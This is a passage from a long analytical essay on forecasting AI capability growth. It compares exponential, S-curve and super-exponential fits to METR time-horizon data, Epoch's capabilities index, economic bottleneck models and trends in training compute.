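Early data therefore contain almost no information about the ceiling. Suppose one forecaster thinks the ceiling is 100 times the present level and another thinks it is 10,000 times. Their curves differ by less than 1% up to now, which is smaller than the error in most measurements. But the turning points, where $A$ reaches half its ceiling, are 6.6 doublings apart.

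People who prefer S-curves reply that an exponential will eventually be wrong, and that leaving out the slowdown encourages readers to assume growth will never slow. They would rather see a rough guess at the ceiling than none. Defenders of exponentials answer that a model can be useful over a limited range, just as engineers treat a spring's force as proportional to its stretch without modelling when it breaks. A guessed ceiling can also give false precision, because small changes in the data shift it a lot. A forecaster can address both concerns by stating how far ahead the exponential is meant to apply.

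Even a rough independent estimate of the ceiling would help forecasters more than a better curve fit. Misjudging the ceiling by a factor of $k$ shifts the turning point by only about $\log_2 k$ doublings, as with any distant threshold. Solar's share of energy cannot exceed 100%. An S-curve with that ceiling and the same early growth reaches 20% only eight months later than the exponential. Even with a ceiling of 40%, the delay is about two years. Saturation therefore explains little of the forecast error, and the underlying growth rate must have fallen for other reasons.

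### How long should a trend last?

Alexander accepts that all exponentials end but denies that this justifies predicting an early end. Besides the solar forecasts, he cites United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon level off, though in many countries they kept falling. He also cites an S-curve that researchers fitted to METR's time horizons shortly before a new model far exceeded it.

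He thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what drives a trend. Epidemiologists can predict when an epidemic will slow because they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people it can still infect. For a trend that nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's Law, which is the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has lasted already. The argument is that an observer probably hasn't arrived at a special moment. If today is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life, a trend that has lasted $T$ years will end within another $s$ years with probability

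$$P = 1 - \frac{T}{T+s}$$

Alexander dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then $1 - 7/9$, or 22%, as he says. It has an even chance of lasting at least seven more years.

This result is less firm than it looks because it depends on the formula, the choice of trend and what counts as an end. Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but under this formula seven years is the median and the average is infinite. Making the average seven years requires squaring the fraction $T/(T+s)$, which raises the chance of an end within two years to 40%. METR's fastest doubling time, 89 days, comes from a fit that begins in 2024. That trend was only about two years old at the start of 2026, so under the rule it had an even chance of ending within two more years. Alexander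 also counts any change in the trend's shape as an end, including an acceleration.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to notice and write about a trend when it has been unusually steep. A trend's age seems to be informative in some fields but not others. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer records, as Lindy's Law would suggest. But Pritchett and Summers found that predicting a country's growth from its past 15 or 20 years was not consistently better than using its past ten. When they wrote, China had grown rapidly for about 35 years. Under Lindy's Law, the chance that this growth would end within a decade was only 22%, but their regressions predicted a sharp slowdown as the normal outcome.

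Alexander's examples also all involve someone predicting a slowdown too soon. Examples of the opposite mistake are just as easy to list. Pritchett and Summers mention Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, which in 1961 gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, and the common belief in the late 1980s that Japan would keep outgrowing everyone else. Showing which mistake is more common requires studies that count every case in a group. Their results support predicting an early slowdown in the growth of countries and company profits, but continued cost declines for improving technologies.

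Alexander's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Someone who claims that a trend will stop before a particular level needs a reason for choosing that level, and the fact that all exponentials end is not one. Someone who claims that the trend will reach that level also needs a reason.

### When a growth rate deserves trust

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend roughly as far ahead as their data reach back. Beyond that, errors in the estimated rate dominate, and by Lindy's Law the trend will more likely than not have changed by the forecast date. A forecaster with three years of data should therefore put little weight on the exact rate in a ten-year forecast, however well a line fits the data.

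A forecaster can't tell from one case, however long its record, how often similar trends break. Estimating that requires many independent cases, including those that stalled. Pritchett and Summers could estimate $b$ for countries because they had such a group. Without one, a forecaster has to guess how much of an unusual growth rate will carry over. Counting cases can mislead if they share a cause, since ten AI models whose developers all relied on the same growth in computing power are closer to one case than to ten.

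A known mechanism helps when it identifies what the growth depends on. One candidate for technology costs is Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If cumulative production $X$ grows exponentially at a rate $q$, and cost is proportional to $X^{-w}$, cost falls at a steady rate of $wq$ a year, so the law gives the same forecast as a simple trend in time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that Wright's law forecasts only slightly better than a time trend, and that in most cases both err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law becomes more useful when production slows, because it implies that the fall in cost should slow too.

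The last check is how many doublings remain before a ceiling. Solar energy supplied 0.22% of the total, so its share could double at most 8.8 times, regardless of its past growth. Ceilings can also depend on money. Alexander describes how the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each of which reached its limits before a better one replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because no government or company had enough reason to pay for the next generation. An engineer could have estimated each engine's limit, but predicting whether there would be another engine required knowing who wanted to fly faster and how much they would spend.

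## Whether AI data can show which curve we are on

An error in the starting level delays a forecast more on some curves than on others, so it matters which curve AI progress follows. People argue most about METR's time horizons, whose doubling time seems to have fallen from more than six months to about three.

### Three doubling times from one record

METR's January 2026 estimates put the doubling time at 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. All three come from straight lines fitted to the logarithms of overlapping data. They differ because growth was uneven, as a few end points from METR's estimates show:

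| Period | Change in horizon | Doublings | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 6.7 | about 220 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 0.5 | about 830 |
| GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 to 320 minutes | 6.0 | about 93 |

A trend line that starts in 2023 includes 14 months in which horizons hardly grew, while one that starts in 2024 leaves out most of them. The flat stretch may be partly noise, since the intervals for GPT-4 (1.6 to 6.9 minutes) and GPT-4o (3 to 10 minutes) overlap.

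The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The 196-day figure did not change with the new tasks, partly because METR could not re-run the three oldest models and kept their old estimates. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the 162 to 223 days it had estimated for the whole period, so some speeding up since 2019 is likely. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure.

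### A step, an acceleration or a burst

The faster pace can be read in three ways. Progress may have moved to a faster exponential and stayed there, perhaps because companies began training models to reason at length and act as agents. It may still be accelerating, as the AI Futures team expects. Or it may be a temporary burst. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) quotes METR's warning that training models as agents might give a one-time boost that runs out.

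The three readings lead to very different forecasts. Suppose each starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 and the target is a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), 8.6 doublings away. For the accelerating case, let each doubling take 8% less time than the last, close to Lifland's median:

| Reading | Doubling times after November 2025 | One-year horizon | Extra delay if the true start was ten times lower |
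|---|---|---|---|
| Burst that has ended | 196 days each | mid-2030 | 21 months |
| Step | 89 days each | end of 2027 | 10 months |
| Continuing acceleration | 89 days, then 8% less each time | mid-2027 | 4 months |

The last column assumes that the measured doubling time is right but the level is wrong. A tenfold error in the level then shifts the forecast date five times as far if the burst has ended as it does if growth is still accelerating.

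### At the edge of the task suite

Newer models should help to decide between these readings, but they are the hardest to measure. In March 2026, METR (2026) explained a mistake in how it had fitted the curve relating a model's success to task length. The method penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% mark at a longer task. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less.

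A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If the cut applied in full to Claude Opus 4.5 and not at all to GPT-4o, the average doubling time between them would rise from 93 days to 99. The correction therefore slowed the recent trend slightly, but it does not show which of the three readings is right.

The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. METR (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report.

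Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Extending the trend from Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 9 hours if progress had stepped up or was accelerating, and about 7 hours if the burst had ended. The interval contains both estimates. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

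METR's own checks show that the 12-hour figure is fragile. When its statistician altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. Excluding the tasks METR had made public lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on five public research tasks.

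These differences barely affect the average growth rate since 2024. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 88 days with the public tasks and 98 without them. But they matter a great deal for judging whether growth is speeding up, which depends on the latest few points. Starting from January's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the increase to Claude Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of about 60 days with the public tasks and about 170 without them. One figure looks like rapid acceleration and the other like a return to the old trend. (If the March correction took the full 20% off Claude Opus 4.5, they become about 50 and 100 days.)

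Most of the alternative methods METR tried also lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. For example, the longest time estimates in a noisy set of tasks are likely to be too high, and they mainly affect the horizons of models that can do those tasks. Errors of this kind make growth look faster towards the end of the record than it was. A main author of METR's original study wrote in a 2026 METR note that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the test suite, similarly argues that the data show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over a few months.

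Later models are no easier to place on a curve. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, a range wide enough to fit all three readings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

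The 80% horizon is further from the limit of METR's task suite. Marcus noted in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at that standard. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is four doublings in a little over 13 months, or one about every 100 days. METR's March correction generally raised 80% horizons, so the older figure would probably be higher today and the growth a little slower. Still, the rise is some evidence against a burst that ended in 2025.

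### Two curves through the same points

More precise measurements would not be enough if very different curves fitted them equally well. titotal demonstrated this with two curves fitted to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the AI 2027 curve, in which every doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last. In the other, the logarithm of the horizon follows a quadratic. If $t$ is years since the start of the forecast in early 2025, the number of doublings since then is

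$$n_1 = \frac{\ln(1 - \alpha t/T_0)}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad n_2 = At^2 + Bt$$

The best fit for the first curve had an initial doubling time $T_0$ of 0.3855 years and a reduction $\alpha$ of 8.38% per doubling. The second had $A = 0.1$ and $B = 2.17$. Both pass through 9.5 minutes at the start. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives:

| Start of year | AI 2027 curve | Quadratic curve |
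|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 2023 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 2027 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 2028 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| 2029 | about 800 working years | 200 hours |
| 2030 | infinite | 1,650 hours |

The curves stay within about 15% of each other for six years, a gap much smaller than the error in any one model's horizon. Both curves are super-exponential, so even a forecaster certain that growth was accelerating could not tell from the data whether the horizon would be infinite by 2030 or still measured in months.

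The next year of data did not favour either curve, because both were too low. For April 2026, the first curve gives an 80% horizon of about two hours and the second a little over one hour, but the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. A forecaster could refit both curves to the newer data, and both would again fit well while predicting different futures.

titotal thought METR was right not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential to so few models. With 11 data points, a third adjustable number was enough to make the forecast depend on the choice of formula, and the full AI 2027 model had many more.

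### An S-curve that models soon passed

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's data to argue for a plateau. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's turning point, where growth in minutes per year starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had argued that any turning point lay far in the future.

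Their second model treats ability as the product of two parts, the underlying language model and its training in reasoning, with an S-curve for each:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the base ability and $r$ is the reasoning ability, which counts only for models trained to reason. The fitted turning points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning ability. Ge and colleagues suggest that growth looked exponential because reasoning ability began to rise rapidly just as base ability was levelling off. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. They expect progress to stall without another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

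They compared the fits by mean squared error, measured on the horizons themselves. The error was 340 for METR's exponential, 204 for the two-part model and 27 for the single S-curve. With horizons in minutes, these correspond to typical errors of about 18, 14 and 5 minutes.

That comparison favours the S-curve for a reason unrelated to the shape of progress. It measures errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to logarithms, so that missing by a factor of two counts equally for every model. In minutes, a 10% error for a model with a three-hour horizon counts hundreds of times more than predicting 40 seconds for GPT-2 instead of two seconds. The score therefore mostly measures how closely a curve follows the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also caution that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's line, and that they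 tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

Newer models provide a better test of the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. This curve turned in June 2025, when METR's original estimates put the best models' horizon at about 100 minutes, so its ceiling was a little over three hours. Adjusting for METR's newer tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer, raises the ceiling to about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released within days of the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours, although the lower end of its interval was close to the adjusted ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, and even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was over 11 hours.

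The two-part model has done less badly because it did not predict a plateau until the second half of 2026. Nobody has published a series of horizons since then that is reliable enough to test it directly. But its reasoning part can at most double after its June turning point, and the models of early 2026 were already well above the trend it was fitted to.

One failed ceiling estimate does not refute the broader argument. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that existing forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. They did not claim that their own forecast was rigorous, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Someone could now fit a new S-curve with a higher ceiling, though METR objects that data from before a slowdown barely constrain the ceiling. The dispute therefore depends on whether another breakthrough will arrive in time, a question Ge and colleagues leave to people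 who know the field.

### Epoch's index and the data inside Anthropic

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows a clearer change of pace. Epoch AI found that the highest score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. It has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so growth has been roughly linear since the change. This fits the step reading best. Marcus noted that Claude Mythos Preview, which looked dramatic on METR's chart, was not far off the ECI's trend.

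Naam gives a rule of thumb for converting the index into time horizons, in which five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 130 days, and the slower pace before April 2024 would mean one every 230 days. This supports METR's data on when progress sped up, but puts the later doubling time closer to 131 days than to 89.

The best evidence for more recent acceleration comes from inside one company. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to results for unreleased models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to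 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and other choices in the analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

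In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi accepts that public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

Even if the doubling of pace is real, comparing two periods does not show whether there was a single jump in late 2025 or a gradual speed-up throughout the year, since either would make the second period faster. METR's guess about the cause matters more here. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and if that is right, better AI should speed up research further. But METR is very uncertain of that share, and says growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is.

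### The same progress on another scale

One difficulty is too little data. Another, which Ord raises, is that the growth rate of an ability depends on the scale used to measure it, and more data would not solve this.

His simplest example is chess, where every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent by 33% a year. Its progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, and neither scale is clearly the natural one.

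Reliability provides a more extreme case. Suppose a system fails ten times in every 100 hours of work and its failure rate falls by one each year:

| Year | Failures per 100 hours | Mean time between failures | Success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 hours | 90.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 20 hours | 95.1% |
| 9 | 1 | 100 hours | 99.0% |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 1,000 hours | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

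The mean time between failures follows the hyperbolic law with $r = 2$ and reaches infinity in year ten, while the failure rate falls in a straight line and accuracy rises to 100%. Ord compares this infinity to the one early equations gave at the edge of a black hole, which turned out to come from the choice of coordinates. He adds that METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures, so even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested. The system might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity.

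Some conclusions hold on any scale that preserves the order of the systems. The following table compares two common changes, raising every score to a positive power and taking its logarithm:

| Conclusion | Still holds after raising to a power? | Still holds after taking logarithms? |
|---|---|---|
| Which system is ahead | yes | yes |
| The date on which a system reaches a given ability | yes | yes |
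| How many months one system is behind another | yes | yes |
| Whether the curve reaches infinity at a finite date | yes | yes |
| Whether growth is exponential, or faster | yes | no |
| The doubling time, and the ratio between two systems | no | no |

Ord shows that the conclusion about infinity holds if each measure grows without limit whenever the other does. It fails for a bounded measure such as accuracy.

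Raising scores to a power also leaves the balance between level and growth rate unchanged. If every score is squared, the logged distance to a threshold and the growth rate both double, so the date $\ln(A^*/A_0)/g$ stays the same. The break-even point $\ln k/\delta$ also stays the same, because both errors double. Taking logarithms, however, turns an exponential into a straight line, so someone who assumes constant percentage growth on each scale will forecast different dates for the same event.

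This limits what we can infer about time horizons from the ECI. A steady rise of 14 points a year implies exponential growth in the horizon only if every doubling takes the same number of points. If longer tasks have more in common, as Lifland believes, later doublings might take four points, then three. The horizon could then grow faster than exponentially while the index rose in a straight line. For the same reason, METR's finding that Anthropic's index is rising twice as fast does not by itself mean that AI is becoming useful twice as fast.

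Changing the tasks matters even more, because it can change which systems look better and how far apart they are. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI performs in their own research work. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. If the two kinds of horizon grew equally fast, OpenAI's real-work horizon would trail by only five doublings. But Naam finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict, so the delay would be growing. His OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and covers only a few months.

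### Data that would separate the curves

The three readings of METR's record predict the following 50% horizons, starting from Claude Opus 4.5:

| Reading | May 2026 | November 2026 | May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst that has ended | 10 hours | 19 hours | 37 hours |
| Step | 22 hours | 91 hours | 375 hours |
| Continuing acceleration | 23 hours | 145 hours | 1,460 hours |

METR's measurements of single models are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. That should be precise enough to tell an ended burst from the other two readings within a year. A step and a continuing acceleration are harder to tell apart, because they differ by only 7% after six months and by a factor of 1.6 after a year. The difference doesn't exceed a factor of two until 2027.

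To measure that difference, METR would need tasks that take people hundreds of hours. Having three people attempt each of 30 tasks of 375 hours would take about 17 working years. Using the 80% horizon would delay the problem only briefly, because a four-hour horizon that doubles every 89 days reaches 16 hours in six months. Comparisons would also be more reliable if METR ran old and new models on the same tasks, since changing the tasks changed the estimate of the recent doubling time from 109 days to 89.

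It would also help to know when companies finished training each model, because they hold models back for varying lengths of time before release. A record of how long each round of AI improvement takes would help too. If rounds were getting shorter because AI was doing more of the work, that would be evidence of continuing acceleration, and it wouldn't require a scale for measuring ability.

Forecasters may not get a clear answer in time to use it. In the accelerating case, the horizon reaches a full working year in June 2027, about a month after the last column of the table.

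## What slower-growing inputs do to a fast trend

Each new generation of AI models needs chips, electricity, money and researchers' time, which grow at very different rates. A fast trend may eventually make the slower-growing inputs unimportant, or those inputs may limit it. The outcome depends mainly on how well the fast-growing input can substitute for the slow ones.

### When the parts add up

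In the simplest case, the total is the sum of its parts, and the fastest-growing part eventually makes up most of it, whatever its starting share, provided that its growth lasts. Suppose an economy has an old sector with an output of 99, growing 2% a year, and a new one with an output of 1, growing 40%. The total's growth rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share, so at first it is only 2.4% a year. By the crossover formula, the sectors are equal after 14.5 years, when the total is growing 21% a year. Ten years later, the new sector makes up 96% of the economy. If the new sector had started at a tenth of its size, it would have reached each of these shares about 7.3 years later.

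Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used this idea to describe the whole of economic history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he kept revising until December 2000, fitted a few exponentials to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred fit from May 2000, there are three:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Date it became the largest part |
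|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson models growth as holding steady for a very long time and then jumping, whereas Kremer and Roodman fit a single accelerating curve to much the same data. Hanson's model misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, but it also has more adjustable parameters.

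Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculated that if another jump of that size came, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks, a new sector that made up a billionth of the economy would need 30 doublings, or about 16 months, to match everything else, so its starting share would hardly affect the date it caught up. In the final version, Hanson wrote more cautiously that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

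Hanson checked his method by fitting it to data up to 1900 only. The doubling time for industry came out at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but the date at which industry became the largest part came out at about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that growth rates were easier to estimate than timing. Later growth doesn't support the 2020 date either. When two parts contribute equally, the total grows at the average of their rates, here about 5.5% a year, but world output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. The forecast of a fourth jump is little more than a guess, because there are only two or three past jumps to learn from.

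Hanson's explanation of why jumps are rare is more useful for judging AI trends. At any time, some process is growing much faster than the economy, and it almost always slows once the size of the economy limits it. Very rarely, a fast process changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match it. When Hanson wrote, computer hardware had been doubling every year or two for decades without causing such a jump.

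### When each part needs the other

Economists use one formula for both outcomes. Let $X$ be a fast-growing input and $Z$ a slow one, with equal weights:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}Z^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number $\rho$ determines the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. With $\rho = 1$ the formula is a simple average and the inputs are interchangeable. When $\rho$ is far below zero, output follows whichever input is scarcer, as when a factory can't make more cars than it has engines. (Hanson joined his growth modes with the same kind of formula.)

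The growth rate of $Y$ is still a weighted average of the two inputs' growth rates, but the weight on $X$ is now

$$s = \frac{X^{\rho}}{X^{\rho} + Z^{\rho}}$$

As $X$ grows relative to $Z$, this weight rises towards 1 if $\rho$ is positive (an elasticity above 1), so the fast input dominates. If $\rho$ is negative (an elasticity below 1), the weight falls towards 0 and the slow input dominates. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the weights stay constant.

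In the following example both inputs start at 1. $X$ then doubles every year while $Z$ stays the same:

| Elasticity | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (simple average) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 513 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 272 | none |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 32 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

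Output in the top and bottom rows differs by less than a quarter after one year, but by a factor of about 400 after ten. A short record of fast growth is therefore weak evidence of which row applies.

The elasticity also determines which input's starting level matters. If the inputs are interchangeable, starting $X$ ten times lower eventually delays output by the time $X$ takes to double 3.3 times, as in any exponential forecast. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same change lowers output in year ten only from 2.00 to 1.98, and even the growth rate of $X$ soon stops mattering, but doubling the slow input permanently doubles the ceiling on output. A forecaster who has measured the fast trend perfectly can therefore still be badly wrong about output if nobody has measured the slow input.

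### Weak links in production and research

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this to an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks from people. They assume an elasticity of substitution below 1 between tasks, so the least productive tasks limit output. They connect this with the economist William Baumol's earlier observation that as farming and manufacturing became more productive, their goods became cheap and their share of the economy shrank, while spending shifted to services that were hard to improve.

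Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, a fixed workforce is spread evenly over the remaining human tasks, and machines are so plentiful that automated tasks no longer limit output. Automating a fraction $\beta$ of tasks can then raise output to at most $1/(1-\beta)^2$ times its level without automation. That limit is 4 times when half the tasks are automated, 100 times at 90%, and 10,000 times at 99%. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, because each one frees workers for the tasks that remain.

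If companies automate 5% of the remaining tasks each year, the limit on output rises at a constant rate of about 11% a year, even as the automated share approaches 100%. Aghion and colleagues describe a similar path in which growth stays exponential and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, although they perform a share of tasks that shrinks toward zero.

They find the same pattern in research. If AI takes over some research tasks and people must still do the others, the number of researchers eventually limits progress. A single round of automation raises the level of technology but, under their usual assumptions, leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. If AI takes over every research task, this limit disappears, and technology in their equations reaches infinity at a finite date. With an elasticity of exactly 1, partial automation can be enough to produce the same result.

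Jones and Tonetti calibrated a model of this kind to historical data on automation. Growth accelerates in their model, but remarkably slowly, because slowly improving human labour still limits output even when machines do most of the tasks. Davidson puts more weight on the case where machines can replace people very effectively, for which standard growth models typically predict explosive growth.

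Both positions imply modest acceleration while people remain essential and very fast growth if they no longer are. They disagree about how long the last tasks will still require people, and data from partly automated economies can't settle that. Even tasks that still require people limit output only if nobody can make the product without them.

### Looking for signs in economic data

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) turns the argument into a set of tests. It models an economy with a fixed workforce and "information capital" whose productivity rises by 10% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25, growth looks ordinary for decades, then exceeds the range of the paper's chart after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below 1, better computers eventually become irrelevant to growth.

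He then looked for signs of the explosive case in American data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* took over three of his six tests and added others, with results as of July 2026:

| Sign of an approaching acceleration | Nordhaus (2017 draft) | Stanford Digital Economy Lab (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour substitute easily | ambiguous | not tracked |
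| Productivity growth is rising | no | neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | yes, but slowly | strong evidence |
| Capital is growing relative to output | no | dropped |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | yes, but slowly | mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss fast productivity growth | no | not yet tracked |

Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests to the point where growth in his model passes 20% a year. Capital's share of income would reach that point around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century. Both estimates assume that the slow trends stay slow, and an acceleration would change that.

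Of the lab's 12 indicators, two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees no decisive evidence overall. Because it compares each indicator with its fitted level in 2010, an indicator can be rated strong even if it has only kept rising as it did before AI. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical trends. It dropped the test of capital relative to output because the ratio could move either way during a transformation.

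All of these tests would give late warning. You and Bye cite an estimate that generative AI earns nearly $200 billion a year. The world economy is about $120 trillion, so even if that revenue tripled in a year, it would add at most about 0.3% to world output, too little to stand out from ordinary fluctuations. Neutral readings in 2026 are therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but weak evidence about whether it will.

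### More code, not much more software

Software is a better place to look for bottlenecks, because AI has advanced furthest there and each stage of production leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed.

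Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180%. With all these tools, the effect shrank at each later stage:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
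| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human work that AI has not sped up as much, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their model fits the data with an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. At that elasticity, writing code even faster would add very little. In the four app marketplaces they examined, the number of new apps had mostly risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

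This is some of the most direct evidence for the weak-link argument, but it can be read in other ways. Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and the matching and several checks reduce this problem but can't remove it. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, and AI may just write longer programs. Quartz (2026) points out that code written today may ship weeks or months later, and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. Some of the missing releases may therefore just be late.

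The elasticity also applies to a process in which people still review the code. If AI became reliable enough to do the reviewing, another step, perhaps finding users, would limit output. The study is strong evidence that a 180% rise in coding does not mean an equal rise in software, but much weaker evidence about where the gains will stop.

### What pays for the growth in compute

AI developers face the same problem with their own inputs. Since 2020, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about 5 times a year (90% interval: 4 to 6), according to Epoch AI, and the largest known training run used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. That growth came roughly from more powerful training systems and longer training runs. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55 times a year, and Epoch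 AI finds that training runs got about 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying the two rates gives about 5.

The length of training runs will probably be the first input to stop growing. Epoch argues that runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of money, presumably because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. It expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Unless they add chips faster, training compute will then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

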